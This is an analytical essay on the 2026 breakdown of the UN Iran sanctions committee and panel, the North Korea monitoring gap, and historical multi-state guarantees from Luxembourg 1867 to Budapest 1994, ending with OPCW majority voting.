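As a result, no committee had a chair. A 2023 rule gives the chairs' duties to the Council's president during January, and the presidents of the following months continued this by informal agreement. They did only urgent work, partly because they also had a presidency to run. According to Security Council Report, some members also thought that smooth substitute arrangements would remove the pressure to reach agreement. The dispute therefore held up the other committees' work too. The Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict, which had no part in the dispute, built up a backlog of seven country reports from 2025 on which it had adopted no conclusions.

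In the spring Colombia proposed a way around the problem. The fifteen members would agree informally on who should chair the Iran committee. The committee would then meet and appoint that person itself, as a 1998 Council note allows, and the Council would publish the list of all the other chairs without mentioning Iran. The three Western permanent members made a concession by accepting this separation. China and Russia apparently disliked the plan because a meeting would make it hard to maintain that the committee did not exist. Although the plan was about as discreet as possible, holding that meeting only made sense if the E3 were right about the law.

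By August the Council had gone longer without committee chairs than in any year since it began recording the appointments in 1979 (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). On 30 July the ten elected members had written to the Council's president that the delay undermined the Council's "credibility, effectiveness and institutional integrity" (quoted in Security Council Report, 2026). Shamala Kandiah Thompson, the director of Security Council Report, suggested filling the undisputed posts first, according to Gungor (2026), in *UN director warns of record institutional impasse in Security Council*. That would give the other committees chairs, but it would also leave the Iran committee without one for as long as Russia and China chose. A more thorough remedy, offered in her organisation's essay, is to assign the posts by alphabetical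 order, regional rotation or lot, so that every committee would have a chair even if the members could not agree.

The Iran committee still did some work, although The National wrote in September that it was "unable to conduct any work" and Kossaify (2026) described it similarly in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. According to Security Council Report, a draft report that Colombia circulated in June lists 13 requests to release frozen assets in the first nine months after the disputed return of the sanctions. The committee considered all 13 without meeting and objected to none. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee, but apparently took no further action.

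The two governments objected to an American update of the sanctions list, to the experts whom the Secretariat proposed, and to Colombia's report, but not to exemptions. Their refusal to recognise the committee cannot explain the difference, because it applies equally to all four kinds of business. They probably let exemptions through because objecting would have kept Iranian money frozen, which neither government wanted. If so, the committee could still make decisions that eased the sanctions, but not ones that would have tightened or publicised them.

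China's presidency of the Security Council in May 2026 shows how much a sanctions committee's work depends on whether members agree about the law. Neither the North Korea committee nor the Iran committee had a chair that month. China briefed the Council on the North Korea committee's work but declined to circulate the Iran committee's report, which Colombia circulated when it took over the presidency in June.

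### Eight candidates and two vetoes

Resolution 1929 of 2010 asked the Secretary-General to create the Iran panel of experts, with up to eight members and an initial term of one year. The Western governments counted a new one-year term from the return of the sanctions, so by their count the mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* pointed out that the committee has no such end date.

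In April 2026 the Secretariat proposed eight candidates, and China and Russia rejected all of them. Nichols explains that the appointments require consensus, but the resolution's wording is looser. Under resolution 1929, the Secretary-General is to create the panel "in consultation with" the committee. On a literal reading, he could have appointed the eight after consulting the committee, despite the objections. But the resolution also places the panel under the committee's direction, and Iran was already accusing the Secretariat of taking sides, so he had good reasons not to try.

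The panel therefore had a mandate for a year but no members. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the American draft to extend that mandate. Nebenzya said that Washington had chosen "to opt for confrontation". The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, replied that the experts would have exposed banned military cooperation between Iran and its partners. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that she also described a wider campaign against such panels, citing delayed or refused appointments to those on Yemen and the Central African Republic.

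The vetoes changed little in practice, since nobody had been monitoring anything and the mandate would have run out nine days later without a vote. The vote did force Russia and China to block the panel in public and then defend their vetoes in the General Assembly on 1 October, whereas a government risks almost nothing by sending a letter to a committee. The vote also made the panel harder to restore. Until September the members only had to agree on eight names, but now they also need a new resolution to create the panel.

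In the Western view, the vetoes did not change the sanctions, because the six resolutions have no end date and only the panel needed renewal. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office conceded that losing the panel would make it harder for the Council and the committee to do their work on Iran.

### North Korea: monitors gone, sanctions undisputed

In the Iran case, the loss of monitors and the dispute over whether the sanctions are still in force both do harm, so that case alone cannot show how much harm comes from losing the monitors. North Korea is a case of losing monitors without such a dispute. Russia and China voted for every sanctions resolution the Council adopted against North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and no government claims that those sanctions have lapsed.

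The UN Security Council created a panel of experts on North Korea in 2009 and renewed it every year. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia complained that the sanctions had no end date and wanted the Council to review them regularly. The other members would not agree to regular reviews in exchange for renewing the panel, and it closed at the end of April.

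Russia may well have had a more immediate motive, since it was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine by then. In the last days of the mandate, UN monitors who had travelled to Ukraine told the committee that debris from a missile that hit Kharkiv on 2 January 2024 came from the North Korean Hwasong-11 series. But Russia's stated reason also matters, because any permanent member that dislikes an open-ended measure is in the same position. It cannot get the measure lifted, so it holds up whatever the Council has to renew. If a council gives its sanctions no end date but has to renew its monitors' mandate every year, any disagreement about the sanctions will threaten the monitoring.

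The rest of the North Korea sanctions system kept operating. The committee still exists, with China and Russia taking part, and the Council heard its regular reports in February and May 2026. But the system lost a common set of facts. The panel had eight members, with all five permanent members represented, so findings in its reports had usually survived scrutiny by a Chinese and a Russian member. This made the reports slow and sometimes bland, but also awkward for Beijing or Moscow to dismiss.

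### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024 eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The eleven are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team has no UN mandate. It publishes reports based on information from member governments, open sources and private researchers.

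The first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. According to the team, Russian-flagged ships carried as many as nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea to Russia in 2024, and North Korea also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles and sent more than 11,000 soldiers. In return, Russia delivered air defence equipment and, between March and October 2024, over a million barrels of refined oil. The Council's annual limit is half a million barrels from all suppliers combined. A second report, in October 2025, covered cybercrime and put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since January 2024 at about $2.8 billion.

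A UN panel with a Russian expert would probably never have agreed on the team's first report. The team also has access to intelligence that governments are reluctant to give to a body with Russian and Chinese members, and no veto can shut it down. Because its members include several of the world's main financial centres, they can freeze assets under their own laws based on what they publish.

The team lacks almost everything else the UN panel had. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel but had not legally required it. Still, a ministry that received a letter from the panel knew that its answer, or its silence, might appear in a UN document. A letter from the team does not put the same pressure on a ministry. The team has no standing of its own to propose names for the UN list, and it has no committee to discuss its recommendations. All eleven members are the United States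 or its allies and partners, so a government that distrusts Washington can dismiss the findings without reading them. North Korea called the team unlawful within days of the announcement. The objection is weak, since nothing prevents states from pooling and publishing information, but it shows how easily a target can shift attention from the evidence to the investigators.

### A monitoring body for Iran

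On 1 October 2026 Waltz told the General Assembly that the United States would seek an "independent, multilateral panel to monitor and report" on the Iran sanctions, while still asking for a UN panel. The National's account of the speech mentions no members, budget or starting date. France had said after the vetoes it would study how to enforce the sanctions, and the Associated Press named a team of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as one possibility.

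A team like the one for North Korea would be less useful for monitoring Iran. When the North Korea team reports that Russia supplied too much oil to Pyongyang, it accuses Russia of breaking a rule that Russia voted for. If a similar team reported that Russia had sent helicopters to Tehran, Russia could accept the facts and answer that the sale was legal. The undecided governments would learn more about what happened, but a report on shipments cannot resolve their doubt about the law.

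The team's membership could make some difference. A team of the three states that triggered snapback and the one that left the nuclear deal would look like Iran's accusers. Adding some Gulf states would make it less purely Western, but hardly more neutral. Bahrain, for example, came under Iranian missile attack in 2026, and its representative called the committee's work "an essential tool" when the Council met in June.

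At the same meeting, according to the United Nations record, Liberia instead suggested that the Council ask the Secretary-General for temporary reporting arrangements run by the Secretariat until members agreed on what to do about the committee. The advantage is that UN staff would write the reports. But a Council request of this kind is a matter of substance, so Russia or China could veto it, and the Secretariat would be reporting on sanctions that Iran already says the Secretariat had no authority to announce.

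The General Assembly could make the request instead. It did something comparable in December 2016, when the Council was deadlocked over Syria and 105 states voted in the Assembly to set up a body to collect evidence of the worst crimes committed in the war. Under Article 12 of the Charter, the Assembly is not supposed to make recommendations on a situation while the Council is dealing with it. Russia would find it awkward to cite that article, because it maintains that the Council stopped dealing with Iran's nuclear programme in October 2025. An Assembly body could not oblige anyone to answer its questions, but it would be part of the UN and have a mandate from more than eleven governments.

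### Which governments apply the Iran sanctions

In most countries, a bank or an exporter has to obey a Security Council resolution only once a national law or decree implements it. The first thing to look for is therefore whether governments adopted one.

The European Union quickly reimposed the UN sanctions on Iran after the UN list was reissued (Iran Watch, 2025). It also brought back sanctions of its own, including a ban on Iranian oil that the UN had never required. Britain added 71 names to its national list. Japan froze the assets of the people and entities on the UN list. New Zealand's regulations took effect on 18 October 2025, the day the last of the UN sanctions ended in Russia's view.

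These countries would probably have put pressure on Iran anyway. Turkey is a more informative case because it borders Iran, trades with it, and voted against resolution 1929 as an elected member of the Council in 2010. Yet on 1 October 2025 it published a presidential decree freezing the assets of people and organisations connected with Iran's nuclear programme. One decree proves little about what Turkish customs officers do, and Turkey had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington that autumn. Still, it is the best sign that the resolutions influenced a government that disliked them.

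Russia and China openly refuse to apply the sanctions. Well over a hundred states fall between these groups, and nobody has a reliable count of what they have done. Under the older resolutions, governments were to report their measures to the committee within 60 days. Now that the committee hardly functions, nobody chases missing reports or compares the ones that arrive. The breakdown has therefore also destroyed the best source of evidence about compliance. Sedehi expected many governments to cite the Council's split as a reason to do nothing. This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed or refuted from public information.

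The 13 exemption requests are a small piece of evidence to the contrary. A government asks permission to unfreeze money only if it has frozen the money and thinks it needs permission, so the requests show that at least one government, and perhaps several, treated the asset freeze as legally binding.

### What the shipments show

The best figures are for oil sales, but they don't measure compliance with the UN, because none of the six resolutions forbids buying Iranian crude. China bought well over a million barrels of it a day in 2025, in defiance of American sanctions.

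There are only scattered reports about the banned goods, which are arms, missile technology and nuclear equipment. In October 2025 CNN, citing European intelligence sources, reported that about 2,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate had reached Iran from China in shipments that began arriving on 29 September. Iran can turn this chemical into ammonium perchlorate, an oxidiser for solid missile fuel. The UN lists name ammonium perchlorate but not sodium perchlorate, although the resolutions also forbid supplying unlisted items that a state finds could contribute to missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. So even if the sanctions are in force, whether China broke them depends on a technical judgment. A panel of experts would have made an initial assessment, and a working committee could have added the chemical to the list.

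In November 2025, American forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean sailing from China to Iran and removed and destroyed military-related cargo, the Wall Street Journal reported a month later. This was enforcement, but one state carried it out using its own intelligence, and the public learned of it from unnamed officials.

The American government has made more sweeping accusations. In an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, an American ambassador alleges that Russia repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and delivered attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, each in breach of a named resolution. The allegations may well be true, but the United States is a party to the dispute and has also fought a war with Iran since February 2026. While the panel still operated, officials in a small foreign ministry could have waited for its report before deciding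 whether to believe such allegations.

The war spoils most other data too. By June 2026 the United States was blockading Iranian ports and Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. If Iran's imports of machine parts fell in 2026, statisticians could not tell how much of the fall was due to resolution 1929 and how much to the US blockade.

Chinese customs figures make the North Korean case clearer. After the Council banned most North Korean exports in 2017, with China voting in favour, China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by about 88 per cent in 2018. The fall came from China's decision to apply pressure rather than from monitoring, since the panel had been at work since 2009 and trade had grown for much of that time. China's enforcement then slackened, and the panel soon documented coal deliveries by sea to Chinese waters, which continued despite the publicity. Monitoring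 did not prevent breaches of the oil cap either, since the panel had reported them before anyone considered abolishing the panel.

Monitors do not secure compliance with sanctions when a powerful neighbour is unwilling to enforce them, and their removal did not start the decline in North Korea's case. They can help willing governments catch smugglers and make it embarrassing for others to pretend that nothing happened. People who regret the loss of the monitoring panels sometimes overstate what they can do.

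### What a UN endorsement adds

If compliance depends so much on what the main trading partners want, the Council's approval might have no separate effect on it. There is some research on this, most of it about periods when the Council was less divided.

In 2004, the political scientists Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied how the American public reacts when its government uses or threatens force. They compared the president's approval rating before and after the militarised disputes that involved the United States between 1945 and 2001. When the Security Council supported the American action, approval rose by up to nine percentage points more than when it did not. Support from other international organisations had no comparable effect.

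Nine points is a large difference, but the Council supported American action in only a handful of these disputes. It did so in cases such as the 1990 invasion of Kuwait, where the public might have rallied anyway. The study also concerns how American voters respond to the use of force, which is quite different from how an importer in Karachi decides whether to buy from Iran.

In 2000, Daniel Drezner examined why sanctions by many countries had long seemed to succeed less often than sanctions by one. He concluded that coalitions tend to break down because their members are tempted to resume trade, and that they hold together much better with the backing of an international organisation. This is the most encouraging finding for anyone who wants an endorsing body, but it concerns organisations that helped to keep their members complying, which the Iran committee is in no position to do.

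*Targeted Sanctions* by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho (2016), the largest study of the UN's own record, divides the UN's targeted sanctions since 1991 into some sixty episodes and assesses the effect of each. The sanctions changed the target's behaviour in only about one episode in ten and limited what the target could do in somewhat more than a quarter. Almost every episode also involved other measures, such as US or EU sanctions, a peacekeeping force or negotiations, so the figures reflect the combined effect of all the measures rather than that of the UN sanctions alone.

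These datasets record UN support as present or absent, so they have no category for sanctions that eleven members of the Council treat as binding and two permanent members treat as no longer in force. They also have a selection problem, because the Council has usually imposed sanctions when no permanent member cared enough to object. Success in those cases may be due more to the agreement among the great powers than to the resolution that recorded it. The great powers no longer agree over Iran, but in the Western view the resolution is still in force. The older results do not show how much of the sanctions' effect remains in that situation.

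An argument in Chapman's later work favours the E3. He holds that the public treats the Council as a source of information. People are persuaded when a member that usually opposes a government approves of its policy, but they learn little from a known rival's veto, because they expect it. On that reasoning, the vetoes of September 2026 would have done little damage to the sanctions among people who already discount Russia's motives. But the British and French votes in favour were no more surprising, because the two countries had brought the sanctions back themselves. People could learn something from the choices of members with less at stake. Of these, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, while others, including Liberia and Colombia, voted for the panel.

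## What a guarantee requires when one guarantor refuses

A government that doubts whether the Security Council will act for it can instead ask individual states for guarantees. These need no committee or yearly renewal. But they usually come from several states at once, and one of those states may refuse to act when called on. The wording of the guarantee then determines what the others must do.

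Under a joint guarantee, which older treaties call collective, no guarantor is obliged to act unless they all act together. Under a several guarantee, each must act whatever the others do. A treaty can also give each guarantor a right to act alone without obliging it to.

| Type of guarantee | What the others owe if one guarantor refuses | What the refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Nothing, though they may choose to act | It releases every other guarantor |
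| Several | The same as before | It withholds one state's contribution |
| Right to act alone | Nothing, though each may act | It cannot stop the others |

### Luxembourg, 1867

In the spring of 1867 France and Prussia nearly went to war over Luxembourg, a grand duchy that belonged to the king of the Netherlands and had a Prussian garrison. France tried to buy the duchy, Prussia objected, and France then demanded that the garrison leave. At a conference in London, Prussia agreed to withdraw its troops if the European powers guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality. The British foreign secretary, Lord Stanley, had offered only a promise to respect that neutrality. At Prussia's request, the treaty of 11 May put Luxembourg's neutrality "under the sanction of the collective (or common) guarantee of the Powers" that signed it. Belgium signed the treaty but was not a guarantor.

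A month later, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, Stanley told the House of Commons that this was a case of "limited liability". The signatories could be called on to act together, but none had to act alone or make up for those that declined. The guarantee gave Britain a right to go to war over Luxembourg but did not necessarily oblige it to.

His father, the prime minister Lord Derby, defended this reading in the House of Lords in July 1867 by comparing two treaties from 1856. In the first, signed in March, seven powers guaranteed "in common" that they would respect the Ottoman Empire's territory. About two weeks later, three of them, Austria, Britain and France, signed a second treaty that guaranteed the same thing "jointly and severally". Derby argued that they would not have needed the second treaty if the first had already bound each of them separately.

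The example supports his reading of the words, but it is weaker evidence than he supposed that guarantees are effective when they bind each guarantor separately. When Russia invaded the Ottoman Empire in 1877, none of the three guarantors went to war to defend it.

Lord Houghton had put the main objection to Derby in the same debate, also recorded in Hansard. The states most likely to march into Luxembourg, France and Prussia, were both guarantors, so if a violation by one guarantor released the others, the guarantee would fail in the case that had made it necessary. The Duke of Argyll thought that if one signatory broke the treaty and all the rest called on Britain to help enforce it, Britain would be legally bound to join them. On that reading the duty is still joint, but the violator's agreement is no longer needed. Derby disagreed and said that after a violation each remaining power could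 decide for itself.

Stanley's best defence was that a stronger promise was not available and that a refusal would have meant war. Britain had hesitated for days even over the collective wording. Luxembourg escaped invasion when France and Prussia fought in 1870, but German troops occupied it on 2 August 1914. According to The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*, Sir Edward Grey, then foreign secretary, had the guarantee examined and concluded that no signatory had to defend Luxembourg unless all of them did. Germany was a signatory as Prussia's successor, so the condition could not be met.

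### Belgium, 1839 and 1914

Two days later Germany invaded Belgium, and that evening Britain went to war. The government relied on the treaty of 1839, in which Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia had guaranteed Belgian neutrality.

The treaty puts the articles on Belgium "under the guarantee" of the five monarchs but does not specify whether that guarantee is joint or several, so the wording does not explain the difference. Derby had told the Lords in 1867 that the five powers bound themselves separately to defend Belgium, but the treaty does not use the word "separately". The Lonsdale Battalion's history calls the guarantee collective and mentions recurring debates about Britain's individual liability.

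Governments had already acted on different readings of their promises to Belgium. In 1832, the Dutch refused to hand over territory that an earlier treaty had assigned to Belgium. Austria, Prussia and Russia declined to use force, but Britain and France sent ships and troops.

In 1870, with France and Prussia at war on Belgium's border, the British prime minister, William Gladstone, supplemented the old guarantee with a temporary treaty with each side. The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French* records a "fixed determination to maintain the independence and neutrality of Belgium". Britain would fight beside France to defend Belgium if Prussia entered it, and beside Prussia if France did, but neither army entered. The treaties dealt with Houghton's objection by naming in advance who would act if either of these guarantors violated Belgium's neutrality.

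Gladstone also rejected as "impracticable" the view that a guarantee binds every party regardless of its circumstances when the time comes to act. Grey read this passage from Gladstone's speech, excerpted by The Lonsdale Battalion, to the Commons on 3 August 1914. A few days earlier, the cabinet had concluded that its response to an invasion of Belgium would be a matter of policy more than legal obligation. Ministers spoke of the treaty more firmly once Britain was at war. David Lloyd George, in a speech printed in The Lonsdale Battalion's *Great Speeches of the War*, called it "a solemn treaty" to defend Belgium and asked why other signatories had not performed their obligation.

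Britain therefore treated an ambiguous promise as several when it wanted to fight. It had strong reasons to fight, since a hostile power on the Belgian coast would threaten it directly. A member of Parliament had pointed out in 1867 that this was not true of Luxembourg. The treaty still mattered, because it gave a divided cabinet and public a reason to fight that they could share. But 1914 is poor evidence that a several guarantee will make a state act against its interests.

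### Locarno and the Rhineland, 1925–1936

The *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (Office of the Historian, 1925), negotiated at Locarno, explicitly commits the five states to guarantee "collectively and severally" Germany's western borders and the ban on German troops in the Rhineland. Britain and Italy acted as outside guarantors for the other three.

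The treaty also assigned the question of breach to the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. There were two routes to action:

- In an ordinary case, a party took its complaint to the Council. Once the Council was satisfied that there had been a breach, each guarantor had to come "immediately to the assistance" of the injured state.
- In a flagrant case, each guarantor had to help before the Council reported. But first it had to satisfy itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that troops crossing a border, fighting or massing in the zone made immediate action necessary.

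On 7 March 1936 Germany sent some 30,000 soldiers into the Rhineland. It claimed that France had already broken the Locarno treaty by making a pact with the Soviet Union, much as Iran and its accusers each say the other side broke the nuclear deal (JCPOA) first. France and Belgium went to the Council, which heard the German representative before voting on 19 March.

The voting rule worked well, since Germany voted against the resolution but could not block it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Left bank of the Rhine (Art. 42 to 44)*, the Council left out the votes of Belgium, France and Germany when it determined whether it was unanimous. Papers Past's *Germany Held Guilty*, a newspaper report from the time, gives the result as eleven to none, with Chile abstaining and Ecuador absent. The Council found that Germany had "committed a breach of Article 43 of the Treaty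 of Versailles" by sending the troops.

Read plainly, the ordinary route obliged Britain and Italy to help at once after this finding, but neither did. The four other Locarno powers did not treat the move as unprovoked aggression. No soldier had crossed an international border, and the powers never decided whether troops spread through several towns counted as an "assembly" of forces. However, these points bear on the flagrant route and are a weak excuse once the Council has found a breach.

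Britain and Italy instead gave France and Belgium letters promising help with "any measures which shall be jointly decided upon" if conciliation failed. That condition turned a several guarantee back into something close to a joint one, since help now depended on the guarantors agreeing. Italy was also unlikely to enforce the guarantee, because the League had imposed sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia.

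France, the injured state, did not insist either. It told the Council that France had the right to take "brutal and decisive measures" but relied on the Council's wisdom, according to another report in Papers Past. French commanders did not want to move without a general mobilisation, and few people in Britain wanted to fight over German soldiers on German soil.

The four powers proposed an international force along the border, new pacts and a ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice on the Franco-Soviet treaty. Germany rejected the plan on 24 March. That day the League Council put off a draft resolution on remedies, and kept postponing it until 1939, the last year the Council met.

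The Locarno treaty had removed the violator's veto and settled who could rule that a breach had occurred, but it could not make governments willing to act on that ruling. Hitler's troops stayed in the Rhineland, and France and Belgium lost the buffer that would have made a later attack harder.

### Cyprus, 1960 and 1974

The *Treaty of Guarantee* (Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1960), which accompanied Cypriot independence, dealt directly with a guarantor's refusal. In it, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom guarantee the island's independence and constitution and undertake to prohibit activity that promotes its partition or its union with another state.

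Article IV requires the three guarantors to consult after a breach. If joint action proves impossible, each "reserves the right to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" what the treaty created, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Concerning The Establishment of The Republic of Cyprus*. A guarantor that disagrees therefore can't block the others, but the clause doesn't require any of them to act.

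On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios. The coup's backers wanted union with Greece, which was then under military rule. Two days later the Turkish prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined. On 20 July Turkey launched its operation, "invoking the Treaty of Guarantee", according to *Events in the Summer of 1974*, an account by UNFICYP, the UN peacekeeping force on the island.

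Turkey had a strong case at this point. One guarantor had helped to cause the breach, and another would not act. Turkish Cypriots had suffered serious violence in 1963 and 1964 and feared more. Ecevit said Turkey was fulfilling a legal responsibility as a guarantor.

The Security Council met that afternoon and unanimously adopted resolution 353, which demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention and called on the three guarantors to negotiate. Speakers in the UN Security Council's *Seventeen Hundred and Eighty-First Meeting* (1974) blamed several parties. The American representative held Greece heavily responsible but doubted that any foreign military intervention in Cyprus had ever been justifiable. France regretted that delays in the Council had "perhaps prompted one of the parties" to invoke the treaty. Costa Rica attributed the delay to disagreement among the five permanent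 members. On that view, deadlock in the Council had given a state an occasion to act alone under a separate treaty.

The Cypriot government answered that "action" in Article IV meant peaceful action, since the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Drawing on interviews with the Greek negotiators, Kareklas (2022) recounts in *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* that Turkey wanted the clause to say "military" action and Greece refused. They settled on "action" alone, so each side could believe its own reading was right.

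Kareklas adds that even an explicit right to invade would be void, because a treaty cannot override the general ban on force. Some eminent lawyers disagreed, including Ian Brownlie, who thought a state could consent by treaty to a later intervention. Cyprus replied that the 1960 settlement had been forced on it. Kareklas also objects that Turkey skipped the required consultations. Ecevit consulted Britain but not Greece, although it is hard to see what Greece would have agreed to, since it was behind the coup.

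The purpose clause is a better test, because it applies even if "action" includes invasion. By 23 July the coup government and the military regime in Athens had both fallen, and the guarantors then began talks in Geneva. On 14 August Turkey attacked again and extended its control to more than a third of the island. Its troops are still there, and Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state in 1983. An operation with the "sole aim" of restoring the 1960 constitution could not end in the partition that the same treaty prohibits.

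On 29 July the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accepted the first landing as the exercise of a treaty right, but after the August offensive its members no longer took that view. The treaty did not specify when permission to intervene ended. It set no date for withdrawal and did not appoint an outside body to decide when the aim had been achieved.

Article IV gave the guarantors only a right to act, so Britain could refuse without clearly breaking the treaty. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military means to intervene, and that the government refused to explain why it had not done so.

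### Budapest, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia and to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum with Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994.

The three promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and not to use nuclear weapons against it except in response to certain attacks. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to "seek immediate" Security Council action to assist Ukraine if it faced aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".

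American negotiators insisted on calling the promises in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum "assurances", because they understood a guarantee to imply a duty to fight. None of the three signatories that gave the assurances, the United States, Britain and Russia, promised to defend Ukraine. They promised to seek Security Council action to help it, but that clause is usually read as applying only when nuclear weapons are involved. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion in 2022 broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force, but neither clearly triggered the duty to go to the Council.

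The Security Council took up both attacks anyway. In March 2014 thirteen members supported a draft declaring the Crimean referendum invalid, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. In February 2022 eleven members supported a draft deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. If the clause had applied, Britain and the United States would have fulfilled their duty to "seek" action by proposing a resolution, and Russia would have vetoed that too. In 1936 the League Council could at least find a breach without the violator's consent.

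The consultation clause gave Ukraine little more help. When Ukraine asked for talks in March 2014, Russia did not attend. President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv might have produced a new state, and that Russia had signed no binding agreements with it.

Ukraine later received very large amounts of weapons and money from the United States, Britain and many governments that had not signed the Budapest Memorandum. The memorandum strengthened the political argument for helping but did not specify how much help to give or for how long, so Ukraine had to negotiate for each delivery during the war.

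### Paralysis or self-serving action

A rule that makes it easier to act after a real breach usually also makes it easier to act on a pretext. Suppose that three guarantors decide independently, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of being willing to act after a real breach and a 10 per cent chance of wanting to use a doubtful incident for its own ends.

If all three must agree, they act on a real breach about 51 per cent of the time and abuse one doubtful incident in a thousand. If any one of them may act, at least one responds to a real breach more than 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that one abuses a doubtful incident rises to 27 per cent. The exact figures mean little because real governments watch one another. The direction of the trade-off would change only if the guarantors' motives were very closely aligned.

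The case for a joint guarantee is strongest when the guarantors are rivals and each fears the others' intervention more than a breach. It can bring in powers that would refuse a stronger commitment, and in 1867 it helped to prevent a war that seemed close. A small state may also reasonably prefer guarantors that do not intervene to one that intervenes and then stays. But it should not rely on a joint guarantee for protection against one of the guarantors unless the treaty lets the others act without the violator's agreement.

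A several guarantee makes most sense when the likely attacker is strong enough to buy off or frighten one guarantor, because the others remain bound. Governments are slow to sign such guarantees because they know they would have to act even if another guarantor refused. Those that do sign may later find reasons why the duty has not arisen, as Britain and Italy did in 1936. The promise is most credible when the guarantor has its own interest in the outcome and has already prepared its forces.

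The right to act alone is easiest to defend when harm comes faster than any council can meet and the people at risk have one plausible protector. That protector is usually willing to intervene because it has its own interests in the territory. A treaty can allow for those interests by letting a guarantor act at once but ending its authority after, say, 30 days unless an outside body in which the guarantor has no vote extends it. Such a clause would have allowed Turkey's first landing in 1974 and made the August offensive an open breach, but it would not have removed the Turkish army.

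## Councils that can outvote a great power

A member's refusal matters less if the treaty lets the other members outvote it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency decide by majority, and no member has a veto. Russia and China have lost important votes in both.

### How the chemical weapons organisation decides

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. They run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All of them belong to the OPCW's Conference, which meets every year and elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms. A Secretariat employs the inspectors.

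*Article VIII* of the treaty, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets different voting rules for the two organs. The Conference is supposed to seek consensus on matters of substance. If it fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours for a last attempt, and then two-thirds of the members "present and voting" can decide, so abstentions do not count. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so abstaining or staying away hurts a proposal as much as voting against it.

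Council seats are allocated by region, with some weight for the size of a country's chemical industry, and no state has a permanent seat. No majority can expel a party from the organisation, but a party normally loses its vote once its unpaid contributions reach two full years' worth.

A different voting rule applies to a challenge inspection, which one party can demand at short notice on another's territory because it suspects a breach. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, stopping one takes three-quarters of the Council, which means 31 votes. As with snapback, the measure goes ahead if the body decides nothing, but no single member controls the result. The rule is largely untested, because no party requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

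### From the Security Council to the Conference

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The OPCW already had a fact-finding mission there, but it could only establish whether chemical weapons had been used. The joint investigation had a time-limited mandate, so Russia, Syria's ally, could end it alone by vetoing its renewal.

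Russia vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate on 24 October 2017, saying it wanted to read their next report first. Two days later the investigators reported that Syria was responsible for releasing the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia rejected the findings and vetoed two more drafts, on 16 and 17 November. Twelve of the fifteen members supported the last one, which would have extended the mandate by only 30 days.

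Eleven states then requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference. According to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of that year's events, the Conference defeated five amendments and adopted a British proposal on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. In the decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), the Conference regretted the end of the joint investigation. It told the Secretariat itself to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria that the fact-finding mission had confirmed or thought likely and on which the joint investigators had not reported. It also let the Secretariat help any party investigating an attack on its own territory.

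Russia objected that only the Security Council may coerce states, and that assigning blame is part of that power. Iran argued that the convention gives the Secretariat no right to assign blame. Supporters replied that the task fell within the convention's scope, while opponents said it required an amendment. Requiring an amendment would have let Syria block the change, because a single vote against defeats an amendment to the convention.

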